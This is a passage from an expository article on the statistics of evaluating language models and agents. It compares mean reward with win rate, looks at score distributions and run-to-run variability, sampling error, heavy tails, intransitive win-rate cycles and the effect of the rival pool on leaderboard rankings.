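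Publishing several numbers also leaves the decision to the reader. Someone choosing between GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 for office work still has to decide whether one success in three is enough. Developers can exploit this by advertising whichever number makes their model look best, unless the benchmark names its main measure in advance.

Reward-model scores are also hard to pool across prompts, because they include an arbitrary constant for each prompt. These constants cancel when two models' means are subtracted on the same prompts, but they remain in a pooled distribution. If a reward model adds 100 to every score on half of the prompts, the worst 10% of outputs will probably all come from the other half. Performance profiles and worst-case averages over many prompts therefore need scores that mean the same thing on every prompt, such as money earned or tests passed.

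### Whether a transformed mean is enough

Supporters of expected utility have a more fundamental objection, since their theory already averages the value of each score to the user, not the raw score. This covers many of the concerns above. Someone who needs a score of at least 5 can count outputs that reach it as 1 and the rest as 0, which gives A a mean of 1 and B a mean of 0.7. Someone who is risk-averse can use the square root of the score, which gives A a mean of 2.45 and B a mean of 1.85. Every point on a performance profile is a mean of transformed scores, and a dominance test shows whether every transformation in a family gives the same ranking.

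This approach works for repeated attempts only if the tester scores them as a group. Transforming single-run scores cannot separate the erratic agent from the steady one, because both succeed on 70% of runs. But the tester can score each group of three runs 1 if all three succeed and 0 otherwise, and the mean of those scores is pass^3. Similarly, the mean reflects the value of a well-calibrated confidence report only if the tester scores what happens after the user decides whether to trust the agent.

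Worst-10% averages, by contrast, can break the independence axiom. In the version of the opening example where B scores 9 or 0, A's worst-10% average is 6 and B's is 0. If a service sends 10% of its requests to one of these models and the other 90% to a model that always scores 10, the worst 10% of its outputs are exactly those from A or B, so its worst-10% average is 6 with A and 6.3 with B. The ranking reverses, even though the other 90% of requests get the same outputs either way.

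The mean of a transformed score can't behave like this, because the 90% would add the same amount to both sides. There is a formula for the worst-p average that shows where the difference comes from:

worst-p average = maximum over t of { t − E[max(t − X, 0)] / p }

For any fixed t, the expression in braces is the mean of a transformed score. But the best t depends on the distribution. It is 0 for B alone and 9 for the service that uses B. Quantiles fail in the same way. A has a higher 10% quantile than B when each works alone, 6 to 0, but the service with B has the higher one, 9 to 6.

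Whether this is a defect depends on what the user is responsible for. A regulator who wants the worst-served tenth of patients to get adequate advice is judging the whole service, and the quality of the other 90% determines who is in that tenth. A person choosing a model for their own requests has no reason to change their choice just because other people's requests go elsewhere. A transformed mean suits that person better, provided they can say how much worse a score of 0 is than a score of 6.

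## What output distributions look like, and how many samples reveal them

The examples so far use invented scores. Mean reward and win rate can rank two models in opposite orders only when the margin between their scores is skewed, so how much the choice of measure matters in practice depends on how real scores are distributed. Several research groups have drawn hundreds or thousands of outputs from one model on one prompt, mostly to study how to pick the best one, and their histograms show how skewed the scores are.

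### Reward-model scores on a single prompt

In *Sample, Don't Search*, Faria and Smith (2025) took nine school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset and drew 1,024 responses to each from Tülu3-8B-SFT, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They scored the responses with a reward model from the same family. The scores for each problem formed two clusters, each of which looked roughly normal, with its own mean and spread. They saw the same pattern with all three reward models they used.

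Scores on a harder mathematics test were less regularly distributed. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) took two partial answers by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to a problem from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. They sampled 5,000 completions of each and scored them with a reward model. The bulk of the scores was irregularly distributed, but the top 20% closely followed the tail of a normal curve. For nine more partial answers, the bulk of the scores was skewed, in some cases with several peaks, but the upper tails again looked normal.

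Li and colleagues measured the fit by comparing the quantiles of the scores with those of a normal distribution. The R² was 0.985 and 0.971 for the two full distributions, and 0.996 and 0.999 for their upper tails. The values for the full distributions are weaker evidence of normality than they seem, because a flat distribution would get about 0.95.

When the upper tail of a distribution is normal, rare high scores contribute little to the mean. The top 0.1% of a normal distribution averages 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, so those outputs raise the mean by about 0.003 standard deviations. If most reward-model scores are distributed this way, any disagreement between mean reward and win rate has to come from the body of the distribution or its lower tail.

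*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the largest samples, with 8,192 responses from Qwen3-4B-Instruct to each of four prompts. The prompts concerned a scrolling script, a modal-logic agent, topics for motivational stories, and questions for a railway recruitment exam. A reward model with 70 billion parameters scored the responses, and the researchers chose the prompts without looking at the scores. All four distributions had a longer tail on the low-scoring side. Their skewness, which is 0 for a normal curve, ranged from −0.22 to −0.75. The creative-writing prompt was the most skewed and also had more extreme scores than a normal curve, with an excess kurtosis of 1.19.

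Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *BEACON* that scores for a single prompt were usually close to normal. Occasionally, most responses scored high and a few scored far lower. Their algorithm, which decides when to stop sampling, handles these outliers by replacing any score below the predicted 1% quantile with the running average. This makes sense for finding the best response, but doing it when estimating a mean would remove failures that should be included.

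### How much disagreement this skew can cause

For a smooth, mildly skewed distribution, there is a rough rule:

median − mean ≈ −(skewness / 6) × standard deviation

With a skewness of −0.75, the median is about 0.125 standard deviations above the mean. But the ranking depends on the margin between two models, and much of the skew cancels when one is subtracted from the other. It cancels completely if both models' distributions have the same shape and spread.

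Suppose instead that two models have equal spreads, but one has the most skewed of Aouad and colleagues' four shapes and the other has the least skewed. The margin then has a skewness of only 0.19 in absolute value, and its mean and median differ by 0.03 standard deviations. If the models had equal means, the more skewed one would win about 51.2% of comparisons, and distinguishing that from 50% would take about 6,000 comparisons.

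The gap between median and mean can be much larger when scores fall into two clusters. Model B in the opening example, which scores 7 or 0, has a skewness of −0.87, not far from the smooth case's −0.75. But its median is 0.65 standard deviations above its mean, about five times the gap in the smooth case. Skewness alone is therefore a poor guide to the gap, and testers need to look at the histogram.

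Suppose the average margins between pairs of models vary normally around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.25 times the margin's own spread, about the size of the gain in the short-story training run described earlier. With the smooth shapes above, mean and win rate would disagree on how to rank roughly one pair in twenty. If every pair consisted of a perfectly steady model and one with B's clusters, they would disagree on half of all pairs. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, since each histogram above comes from a single model. But they show why it matters whether the two clusters are common and whether they reflect real differences in quality.

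### Where the two clusters come from

Faria and Smith suspect that the clusters come from how the reward models were trained. Bradley-Terry training pushes the scores of chosen and rejected responses apart, so it might produce two clusters even if response quality varied smoothly.

A simpler explanation is that answers to mathematics problems are either right or wrong. Wan and colleagues separated the scores of correct and incorrect answers and found that each group formed a bell shape, with a lower mean for the incorrect answers. A model that solves a problem some of the time would produce a mixture of the two. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers pooled many prompts, and correct answers may score higher partly because they come from easier problems.

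Wan and colleagues also describe their reward models as trained on pairwise preferences, yet the scores for most of their prompts formed a single bell shape. So training on pairwise preferences doesn't always split the scores into two groups.

Both explanations could be partly right. When a reward model ranks a training pair correctly by a margin of m, the loss still pushes the two scores apart with a strength of 1 − σ(m), which is 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.002 at a margin of 6. If people disagree about which response is better, their labels push in opposite directions and the gap settles at a finite size. If everyone prefers the correct answer, there is no opposing push, so the gap keeps growing slowly for as long as training continues. Training could therefore widen a split that was already present in the outputs.

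Such widening can change the ranking by mean without changing the ranking by win rate. Suppose model A solves a problem 70% of the time and model B solves it 65% of the time. Correct and incorrect answers form separate normal clusters, each with a standard deviation of 1. B explains its work slightly better, so it scores 0.36 higher on average when both models are right or both are wrong, and it wins 60% of those comparisons. Overall, B wins 53% of comparisons, however far apart the clusters are, as long as they barely overlap. The mean depends on the distance:

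| Distance between clusters | Higher mean | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | B | 0.11 |
| 10 | A | 0.14 |

The outputs are identical in both rows. Someone who cares mostly about correctness would want A, but A has the higher mean reward only if the reward model scores the clusters far enough apart.

Researchers could test the two explanations by marking each response right or wrong and checking which cluster it falls into. If nearly all the correct responses are in the upper cluster, the split is in the outputs. If both clusters contain a similar mix of right and wrong responses, the split comes from the reward model or from some other feature of the responses. Scoring the same responses with a model trained on ratings would show how much pairwise training widens the gap.

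The bell shape of the individual clusters may be less informative. Faria and Smith attribute it to the central limit theorem, since a neural network adds up very many terms, and Wan and colleagues also cite the theorem. But the theorem applies only when the terms are close to independent, and the terms inside a network can be correlated. Aouad and colleagues' skewed scores show that a large network doesn't have to produce a normal curve.

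### Agents that repeat a task

An agent's score varies far more between runs on some tasks than on others. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt each of 87 tasks five times. The tasks came from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks scored from 0 to 1 with partial credit. The standard deviation between runs was 0.007 on the median task, but 0.350 on the 22 tasks where the result moved between failure, partial credit and a pass.

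The agent passed 19.3% of individual runs. It passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time. *CoworkerBench*, the office-work test described earlier, showed the same mixture of reliable and unreliable successes.

Sediqin and colleagues also ran 50 of these tasks five times with each of several agents:

| Agent | Tasks that changed band |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22% |
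| Muse Spark 1.2 | 24% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38% |
| Grok 4.7 | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46% |

The last row shows how uncertain these figures are. The 87-task experiment suggests that about 13 of the 50 tasks should have changed band with Sonnet 4.6, but 23 did. Five runs are often too few to reveal instability. An agent that passes a task 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing all five runs and looking perfectly reliable.

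On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, 27% to 42% of tasks switched between pass and fail across runs, depending on the agent. A single passing run also overstates how reliably an agent can do such a task. On tasks where Claude Opus 5.5 passed its first run but failed at least one other, it passed an average of 2.7 out of five runs.

Terminal-Bench grades each run pass or fail, so mean score and win rate must rank two agents in the same order if ties count as half a win. With partial credit, the two measures can disagree, and they can easily do so when the spread of scores varies between tasks as it does in Agents' Last Exam. Suppose two agents' scores both have a standard deviation of 0.007 on three quarters of the tasks and 0.35 on the rest. Agent A scores 0.007 higher than agent B on average in the first group and 0.1 lower in the second. If scores are normally distributed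 and never tie, A wins 76% of comparisons in the first group and 42% in the second, or about 67% overall, even though its overall mean is 0.02 lower.

The uneven spread also affects how testers should use a fixed budget. In the 87-task experiment, the variance was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs of the same task. If the tasks are a random sample of the work that users care about, 435 runs give the following standard errors for the agent's average score:

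| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 87 tasks, five runs each | 0.042 |
| 435 tasks, one run each | 0.021 |

To measure an agent's general ability, it is therefore better to add tasks than runs. Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two agents on the same tasks, where differences in task difficulty mostly cancel out. If both agents are as variable as Sonnet 4.6, run-to-run noise gives the difference between their averages a standard error of 0.030 with one run per task and 0.014 with five.

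### How often the rankings differ in practice

There is little direct evidence on this question. The closest thing to a controlled test concerns language models used as judges. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had these judges score responses from 1 to 9, and recorded the probability that the judge assigned to each score rather than just one score. They then tried several rules for predicting which of two responses people preferred.

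One rule picks the response with the higher mean score. Another draws a score for each response from the judge's probabilities and picks the response that is more likely to come out ahead, which amounts to a hard win rate. The two rules were almost equally accurate:

| Judge | Test set | Mean | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | RewardBench | 88.0% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | 83.2% | 83.3% |
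| Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench | 79.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MT-Bench | 81.5% | 81.4% |

RewardBench has 2,985 pairs of responses, so a difference of 0.2 percentage points is about six pairs. Either the rules rarely picked different responses, or each was right about half the time when they differed. A third rule, which subtracted a measure of downside risk from each mean, was slightly more accurate than the plain mean in three of the four cases.

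This test provides little evidence about rankings of language models, because the distributions describe a judge's uncertainty about one fixed response. They are also narrow, with GPT-4o's scores on RewardBench having an average standard deviation of about 0.8 points when it didn't write out its reasoning first and about 0.3 points when it did. The quality of one language model's outputs can vary much more than that.

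Wan and colleagues report both a win rate and an average reward on AlpacaEval 2. They compare several ways of sampling from a model, including RASC, a method that draws a few answers and uses a consistency rule to decide when to stop. For all three models, RASC had a higher win rate than a single answer but a lower reward:

| Model | Win rate, single answer | Win rate, RASC | Reward, single answer | Reward, RASC |
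|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 16.0% | 20.0% | −1.08 | −1.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.5% | 25.0% | −0.85 | −1.15 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 82.0% | 85.5% | −0.98 | −1.02 |

This looks like the disagreement in question, but it may have other causes. The win rate and the reward may come from different scorers that prefer different answers. The differences are also small. Over five repetitions, LLaMA's 16.0% had a standard error of 3.5 points, about as large as its improvement. Methods that pick the answer with the highest reward did much better than a single answer on both measures.

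The experiment with 15 small businesses described earlier used real earnings, and its three models ranked in the same order by mean reward and win rate. The cases so far are not enough to estimate how often the two rankings differ. That would require scoring many outputs from many models on the same prompts with the same scorer, then calculating both measures from those scores.

### Sampling error in each measure

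Even when the two true rankings agree, estimates from a finite sample may not. A single comparison adds 0, ½ or 1 to a win rate, so its variance can't exceed ¼. With n independent comparisons,

standard error of the win rate ≤ 1 / (2√n)

The standard error of a win rate is at most about 3.5 percentage points for 200 comparisons. A 95% margin of error of one point requires about 9,600 comparisons. The upper limit on the standard error holds for any distribution of scores, so a tester can choose the sample size in advance.

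If scores are already available, testers can estimate the win rate more precisely by comparing every output of one model with every output of the other on the same prompt. For two models with the same continuous distribution and 200 outputs each, this cuts the standard error from 3.5 to 2.9 points. The improvement is modest because the 40,000 comparisons reuse the same 400 outputs.

The standard error of a mean is also bounded if the scores have a minimum and a maximum. On a scale from 0 to 10, it is at most 5/√n, or 0.35 points for 200 outputs. The win rate has a guaranteed advantage only when scores are unbounded, as with money earned.

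Even then, the mean can give the clearer result. In the earlier freelance example, model B earns more on average but model A wins more often. Suppose a tester samples 200 jobs from each. B's average lead is $133 with a standard error of about $51, which puts it 2.6 standard errors above zero. A's win rate is 56%. If the tester compares the jobs in pairs, its standard error is 3.5 points, which puts it only 1.6 standard errors above one half. But the $51 estimate is unreliable, because the best 1% of jobs bring in about a fifth of B's earnings, and a sample of 200 contains only about two of them.

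### Rare outputs that decide the mean

In more extreme cases, the mean depends on outputs that a sample will probably miss. Suppose model A always scores 5, and model B scores 4 except once in 1,000 outputs, when it scores 2,004. B's mean is 0.999 × 4 + 0.001 × 2,004 = 6, so B is better on the mean. A sample of 200 outputs from B gives:

| Rare outputs in the sample | Probability | Sample mean |
|---|---|---|
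| 0 | 82% | 4 |
| 1 | 16% | 14 |
| 2 or more | 2% | 24 or more |

No sample of this size has a mean near 6. In the most likely case, every output scores 4, so the estimated standard error is zero and the tester seems to have conclusive evidence that A is better. Resampling the data doesn't help, because it can't produce an output that isn't in the sample. Samples of this size do estimate the win rate well. A's true win rate is 99.9%, and almost every sample gives 99.5% or 100%.

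A tester needs about 3,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing the rare one at least once. With 10,000 outputs, the tester would still fail to put B ahead about 7% of the time. Reducing the standard error of B's mean to half a point takes about 16,000.

If a kind of output doesn't appear in n samples, a tester can be 95% confident that its true frequency is below about 3/n. With 200 samples, this is 1.5%. On a scale from 0 to 10, unseen outputs that rare could change the mean by at most 0.15 points. If scores have no upper or lower limit, rare successes or disasters could change it by any amount.

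Testers can estimate the mean much more precisely by sampling from the prompts where the rare outputs occur. Suppose B's score of 2,004 appears only on 1% of prompts, such as requests to bid for a very large contract, and only in 10% of its outputs there. A tester who draws all 200 samples from those prompts would expect about 20 of them to score 2,004. Weighting the result by 1% then gives B's mean with a standard error of about 0.4 points, which is smaller than 16,000 ordinary samples would give. This works only if the tester already knows which prompts to sample and how common they are.

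### Few runs and the interquartile mean

Small samples have caused problems in reinforcement learning research, where each score may require training a program from scratch. On a benchmark in which programs learn 26 Atari games from a limited amount of play, researchers had often compared programs using only a few runs per game and reported the mean or median without a margin of error. Agarwal and colleagues used 100 runs per game and found that a fuller statistical analysis often didn't support the conclusions drawn from those single numbers.

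They recommended reporting the interquartile mean, with an interval based on resampling the runs within each game. If scores are normal, the mean, the interquartile mean and the median all estimate the same quantity, with different precision:

| Summary | Scores needed for the precision of a mean of 100 |
|---|---|
| Mean | 100 |
| Interquartile mean | about 120 |
| Median | about 157 |

So the interquartile mean is nearly as precise as the mean when there are no outliers. When there are, it can be much more precise, but it no longer estimates the same thing. In the once-in-1,000 example, B's interquartile mean is 4 in practically every sample. That describes the middle half of B's outputs but leaves out the rare output that makes B better on average. A tester who wants to know total earnings therefore can't solve the sampling problem by switching to a more stable summary.

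Tests of agents that earn money also have too few runs. Vending-Bench 2 reports an average over five runs, each simulating one year. An event that happens in 5% of runs is absent from 77% of five-run samples.

### Telling whether a tail is heavy

Li and colleagues estimate the tail from a small sample of outputs to predict the best score in a large sample. Their method fits a normal curve to the top tenth of 20 to 65 scores, or two to seven scores. They prove that the prediction error shrinks as the small sample grows, provided the real tail is normal. If B's first 65 outputs all score 4, no normal curve fitted to them would predict a score of 2,004.

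Testing the assumption is difficult too. A common way to measure how heavy a tail is assumes a power law, in which the probability of exceeding x is proportional to x^(−α) for large x. If α is 2 or less, the variance is infinite, and the ordinary standard error of a mean is invalid. At α = 1.5, for example, halving the typical error takes eight times as many samples instead of four. If α is 1 or less, the mean itself is infinite. The Hill estimator calculates α from the scores above a threshold:

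α ≈ 1 / (average of ln(score / threshold))

This always gives a finite number, even when the data don't follow a power law. Model B's freelance earnings don't, because their logarithm is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5, so their mean and variance are both finite. With an unlimited number of jobs, the estimator would give:

| Scores used | Estimated α |
|---|---|
| Top 5% | 1.6 |
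| Top 1% | 2.0 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.4 |

A tester who used only the top 5% would wrongly conclude that the variance is infinite. The tester could detect the error by raising the threshold, because α would keep rising, whereas a true power law would give a constant value. Seeing that rise requires a lot of data, since even 20,000 jobs would put only 20 in the top 0.1%. With 200 jobs, the top 5% contains ten and the standard error of α is about 0.5, so an estimate of 1.6 would be compatible with an infinite mean, a finite mean and infinite variance, or a finite mean and variance.

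## Ranking more than two models

A leaderboard has to rank dozens or even thousands of models. Mean scores can always do this, but win rates can form a cycle, as they did earlier for models C, D and E.

A cycle is possible even when all the means are equal. Treat each of these three dice as a model and each face as the score of one of its outputs:

| | Faces | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Die A | 2, 2, 4, 4, 9, 9 | 5 |
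| Die B | 1, 1, 6, 6, 8, 8 | 5 |
| Die C | 3, 3, 5, 5, 7, 7 | 5 |

When A rolls a 9, it always beats B. When it rolls a 2 or a 4, it wins only if B rolls a 1. A's win rate over B is therefore ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × ⅓ = 5/9, or about 56%. The same calculation gives B a win rate of 5/9 over C, and C a win rate of 5/9 over A, so each model loses to one of the others more than half the time.

Subtracting 0.1 from each of A's faces gives A the lowest mean, 4.9, but changes no win rate, because no face moves past another.

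### How strong a cycle can be

Economists call this the Steinhaus-Trybula paradox, after the mathematicians who described it in 1959. There is a limit to how decisive the wins in such a cycle can be. Take one model that always scores 3, a second that scores 4 with probability p and 1 otherwise, and a third that scores 2 with probability p and 5 otherwise. The second beats the first with probability p, and the first beats the third with probability p. The third beats the second unless it scores 2 while the second scores 4, so its win rate is 1 − p². All three win rates are equal when

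p = 1 − p², which gives p = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 61.8%

No cycle of three models can have all its win rates above this value. Demler and Demler give the limit for longer cycles. In a cycle of n models, the lowest win rate is at most

1 − 1 / (4 cos²(π / (n + 2)))

In a cycle where each model beats the next and the last beats the first, the lowest of those win rates can be at most 66.7% with four models and 69.2% with five, and this limit approaches 75% as the cycle gets longer. If every model in a chain beats the next more than 75% of the time, the last model can't also beat the first that often.

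The limit applies only to the weakest win in the cycle, so a cycle of three can include a win rate of 98% if the other two are about 50.5%. Multiplying two win rates gives a more useful check. If A beats B with probability p, B beats C with probability q, and p × q is at least one half, then C can't beat A more than half the time. In the experiment with 15 small businesses, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude 84% of the time and Claude beat Gemini 72% of the time. The product is 0.60, so Gemini could not have beaten Astra more than half the time.

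Some kinds of scores can't produce a cycle. Demler and Demler prove this for three models with symmetric score distributions, and it also holds for pass-or-fail scores and for distributions that differ only by a constant shift. In these cases, as described earlier, win rates never contradict the order of the means. A model with symmetric scores can still be part of a cycle with models whose scores are skewed, as die C is. The mild skew measured in reward-model scores usually moves a win rate by only about a percentage point, so any cycle it caused would consist of near-ties.

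These results assume independent outputs on a single prompt. A benchmark with several prompts allows stronger cycles. Suppose three models always get these scores:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model J | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Model K | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Model L | 1 | 3 | 2 |

J beats K on two of the three prompts, K beats L on two, and L beats J on two, so each win rate is 67%, although no cycle is possible on any one prompt. The three win rates can't all be higher than this, because at most two of the statements "J beats K", "K beats L" and "L beats J" can be true on the same prompt. With n models and n prompts, the same rotation gives win rates of (n − 1)/n, so the 75% limit no longer holds.

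Testers can also see cycles that aren't real. If three models are equally good and a tester draws fresh outputs for each pairing, each pairing is a coin flip. Two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles, so the chance of seeing one is 25%. Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, prove that with one fresh output from each model per pairing, the chance is never above 8/27, or about 30%. For the three dice, it is 26%. Seeing a cycle in a small test is therefore almost no evidence that the models really form one. A tester who draws one output from each model and uses it in every pairing can't see a cycle, because three scores always have an order.

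Demler and Demler found a cycle in a medical trial with 25,871 participants in four groups. Judged by how long patients lived, each group beat the next, and the last beat the first. But the win rates were 50.01%, 50.26%, 50.85% and 50.57%. With about 6,470 patients in each group, each win rate has a standard error of at least half a percentage point, so the cycle could easily be due to chance. Ranking the same groups by heart attacks gave a consistent order. Demler and Demler suggest reading a cycle as a sign that no treatment is clearly best, which fits these numbers well.

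### Cycles in the judge's preferences

The dice form a cycle even though everyone agrees that a higher face is better. A judge can also have cyclic preferences among three fixed outputs, in which case the cycle doesn't depend on the shape of the score distributions. Suppose the columns in the last table are accuracy, clarity and brevity instead of prompts, and each row is a single output. A judge who prefers whichever output is better on two of the three criteria will prefer J to K, K to L and L to J.

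Oakes, in *On the Intransitivity of the Win Ratio*, describes a medical version. Some trials compare two patients by who lived longer. If the records don't settle that, they use a second outcome, such as who stayed out of hospital longer. Consider three patients:

- Patient 1 dies after three years and never goes to hospital.
- Patient 2 goes to hospital after one year and is alive after five.
- Patient 3 goes to hospital after 18 months and leaves the study alive after two years.

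Patient 2 beats patient 1 on survival. No one knows how long patient 3 lived, so hospital visits decide the other two comparisons. Patient 3 beats patient 2, and patient 1 beats patient 3, so the three results form a cycle. A judge of language models could produce a cycle in the same way by comparing correctness when it is clear and style when it isn't.

The evidence that people have cyclic preferences is disputed. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, asked 100 students to choose between pairs of gambles, and to answer each question twice. In the most striking set, one gamble paid £15 with probability ⅔ and £3 otherwise, another always paid £10, and a third paid £27 with probability ⅓ and £5 otherwise. About 60% of students made cyclic choices in each round, and 34% did so in both. But the most common cycle was the reverse of the one that win rates would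 give, so most of these students were not simply choosing the likelier winner. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, objects that the original paper's statistical tests can't properly separate cyclic preferences from a mixture of consistent ones.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested whether language-model judges give non-transitive verdicts. They used 20 models' existing answers to the prompts in AlpacaEval, with one answer per model on each prompt, so any inconsistency on a single prompt had to come from the judge. For four sets of three models, GPT-4-Turbo gave non-transitive verdicts on 4% to 8.5% of prompts, and the rate was highest when the three models were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, did so on 21% to 23% of prompts.

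Much of this non-transitivity came from the order in which the judge saw the two answers. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, reversing the order changed at least one of its three verdicts on more than 96% of prompts. But GPT-4-Turbo sometimes gave cyclic verdicts even on prompts where the order made no difference. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the effect of order but led to more non-transitive verdicts.

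These inconsistencies mostly cancelled out over the whole set of prompts. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among the 20 models when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over both orders, and only a few when they chose the order at random. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) checked results for 22 models on 57 subjects and for 4,507 models on 24 tasks. In both cases, one model won more tasks than it lost against every other model, so there was also no cycle at the top.

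The choice of anchor caused more trouble. Xu and colleagues ranked the 20 models by win rate against each of the 20 in turn. Only four models had the same rank in every list, and on average two lists agreed on the positions of just 61% of models. Xu and colleagues blame the judge's inconsistency, but a perfectly consistent judge can have the same problem. The dice show this when their rival always rolls the same number:

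| Rival always rolls | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 67% | 67% | 100% |
| 5.5 | 33% | 67% | 33% |
| 8.5 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Each of the three dice ranks first against one of these anchors. C ranks first against the weak anchor because it never rolls very low, while A ranks first against the strong one because it sometimes rolls very high.

### An older form of the dispute

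Statisticians argued about the same question for estimators, which are rules for guessing an unknown number from data. They usually compare estimators by mean squared error, the average squared distance between the guess and the truth. In 1937 E. J. G. Pitman proposed choosing the estimator that is closer to the truth more often. Mean squared error corresponds to mean reward, and Pitman's criterion corresponds to the hard win rate.

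The two measures can disagree even on a simple problem. A statistician estimating the variance of a normal distribution from five measurements can add up the squared distances from their average and divide the total by 5 or by 6. Dividing by 6 gives the lower mean squared error, 0.333 against 0.360 if the true variance is 1. But *Pitman’s Closeness Criterion and Shrinkage Estimates of the Variance and the S.D* (Yatracos, 2011) shows that dividing by 5 gives the closer estimate 75.6% of the time.

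The total is usually too small, so dividing by the larger number usually makes the estimate slightly worse. Occasionally the total is much too large, and dividing by 6 then reduces a big error. Squaring the errors makes those rare cases count heavily. The disagreement shrinks with more data, but with 50 measurements, dividing by the sample size still gives the closer estimate 58.6% of the time.

Robert, Hwang and Strawderman (1993) argued in *Is Pitman Closeness a Reasonable Criterion* that statisticians should use Pitman closeness very cautiously, if at all. Their most dramatic objection was that it can produce cycles, and they also objected that it can ignore what happens in almost half of all cases. Pitman had already mentioned the cycles in his original paper, as Yoo (1993) notes in *On Pitman domination*. Yoo constructed further cycles and described earlier work in which statisticians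 built estimators that are closer than the sample mean more than half the time, even for normal data.

The best-known reply came from the statistician C. R. Rao. He changed the probabilities in one of Robert and colleagues' examples so that one estimator was closer with probability 1 − 10⁻²³ but still had the larger average loss. He wrote that "a shrewd businessman" might prefer that estimator anyway. Rao wanted to keep closeness as one criterion among several, except when the customer has a definite loss function. Robert and colleagues responded that they hoped people would stop using closeness altogether.

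Rao's example is a good argument against letting an event that will never happen decide the choice, but it doesn't show that closeness is the right alternative. The rare event can dominate the average only because it causes an enormous loss. If the businessman can't lose more than he owns, an event with a probability of 10⁻²³ adds almost nothing to his expected loss, so he can prefer the same estimator and still judge by average loss. Rao's exception for definite loss functions also leaves most of the case for expected utility intact.

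Yatracos offers the narrower defence that cycles don't arise in every problem. If statisticians compare only one positive estimate and shrunken versions of it, such as the total divided by 5, 6 or 7, closeness always gives a consistent order.

Another defence is that cyclic choices are sometimes correct. Butler and Pogrebna describe three investment portfolios, each with an average return of $3 million. Portfolio X returns $4 million with probability ⅔ and $1 million otherwise. Y always returns $3 million. Z returns $5 million with probability ⅓ and $2 million otherwise. X beats Y 67% of the time, Y beats Z 67% of the time, and Z beats X 56% of the time. Someone who earns a bonus for picking whichever of two portfolios returns more should choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X.

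But they can't use this to choose when all three are available. If the bonus goes to whoever picks the best of the three, X is the right choice, because it comes first 44% of the time, compared with 33% for Z and 22% for Y. These numbers can't be calculated from the pairwise win rates alone. A leaderboard also offers all its models at once, so even readers who accept cycles need another rule for choosing among them.

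### Averaging over a pool of rivals

The usual method is to compare every model with the same pool of rivals and average the results, which gives the mean win rate. Each output is scored by the share of the pool it beats, and a model's mean win rate is the average of its outputs' scores, so the ranking can't contain a cycle. Brunner (2020), in *The Success-Odds*, illustrates this with another set of three cyclic dice, which tie when each is compared with a mixture of all three. A, B and C above also tie, each with a win rate of 50% against their mixture. Brunner adds that a different common opponent could give a different result.

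The choice of pool therefore determines how much each difference in score matters. Suppose the rivals' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 10. An output that scores 6 then beats 60% of them, and one that scores 7 beats 70%. The mean win rate is the mean score divided by 10, so the steady model in the opening example leads the erratic one by 60% to 49%. Against rivals that all score 6.5, as seen earlier, the erratic model wins more often.

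A larger pool can be fairer than a single anchor. Xu and colleagues compared all 20 models with each other and fitted Bradley-Terry ratings to the results. After adjustment for answer length, the resulting ranking put 13 of the 190 pairs of models in a different order from human votes on Chatbot Arena, compared with 17 for the single-anchor ranking. This modest improvement required ten times as many comparisons.

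The cost is that adding or removing a model can change the order of the others. Suppose model M beats model N on three of five tasks, and they are the only two models. M's mean win rate is 60% and N's is 40%. The developer of N then submits N-mini, which is slightly worse than N on every task:

| | Against M | Against N | Against N-mini | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
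| N | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| N-mini | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

N is now first, although neither M nor N has changed. Bradley-Terry and Elo ratings have the same problem. If every pair of models plays equally often, the fitted Bradley-Terry ratings rank the models in the same order as their mean win rates, because the fit must match each model's total number of wins.

HELM, a suite of language-model tests from Stanford University, ranked models by mean win rate over 16 groups of tasks. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) found that its top two models, one from OpenAI and one from Cohere, swapped places depending on whether the list included a smaller Cohere model. They expect such cases to be common, because developers often release several sizes of the same model, and the larger version tends to beat the smaller one on everything.

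Win rates suited HELM because its tasks had different metrics, and averaging numbers on different scales gives the most weight to whichever metric varies most. If models score between 0.60 and 0.95 on one task and between 0.15 and 0.20 on another, the second task hardly affects the average, whereas counting wins gives both tasks equal weight.

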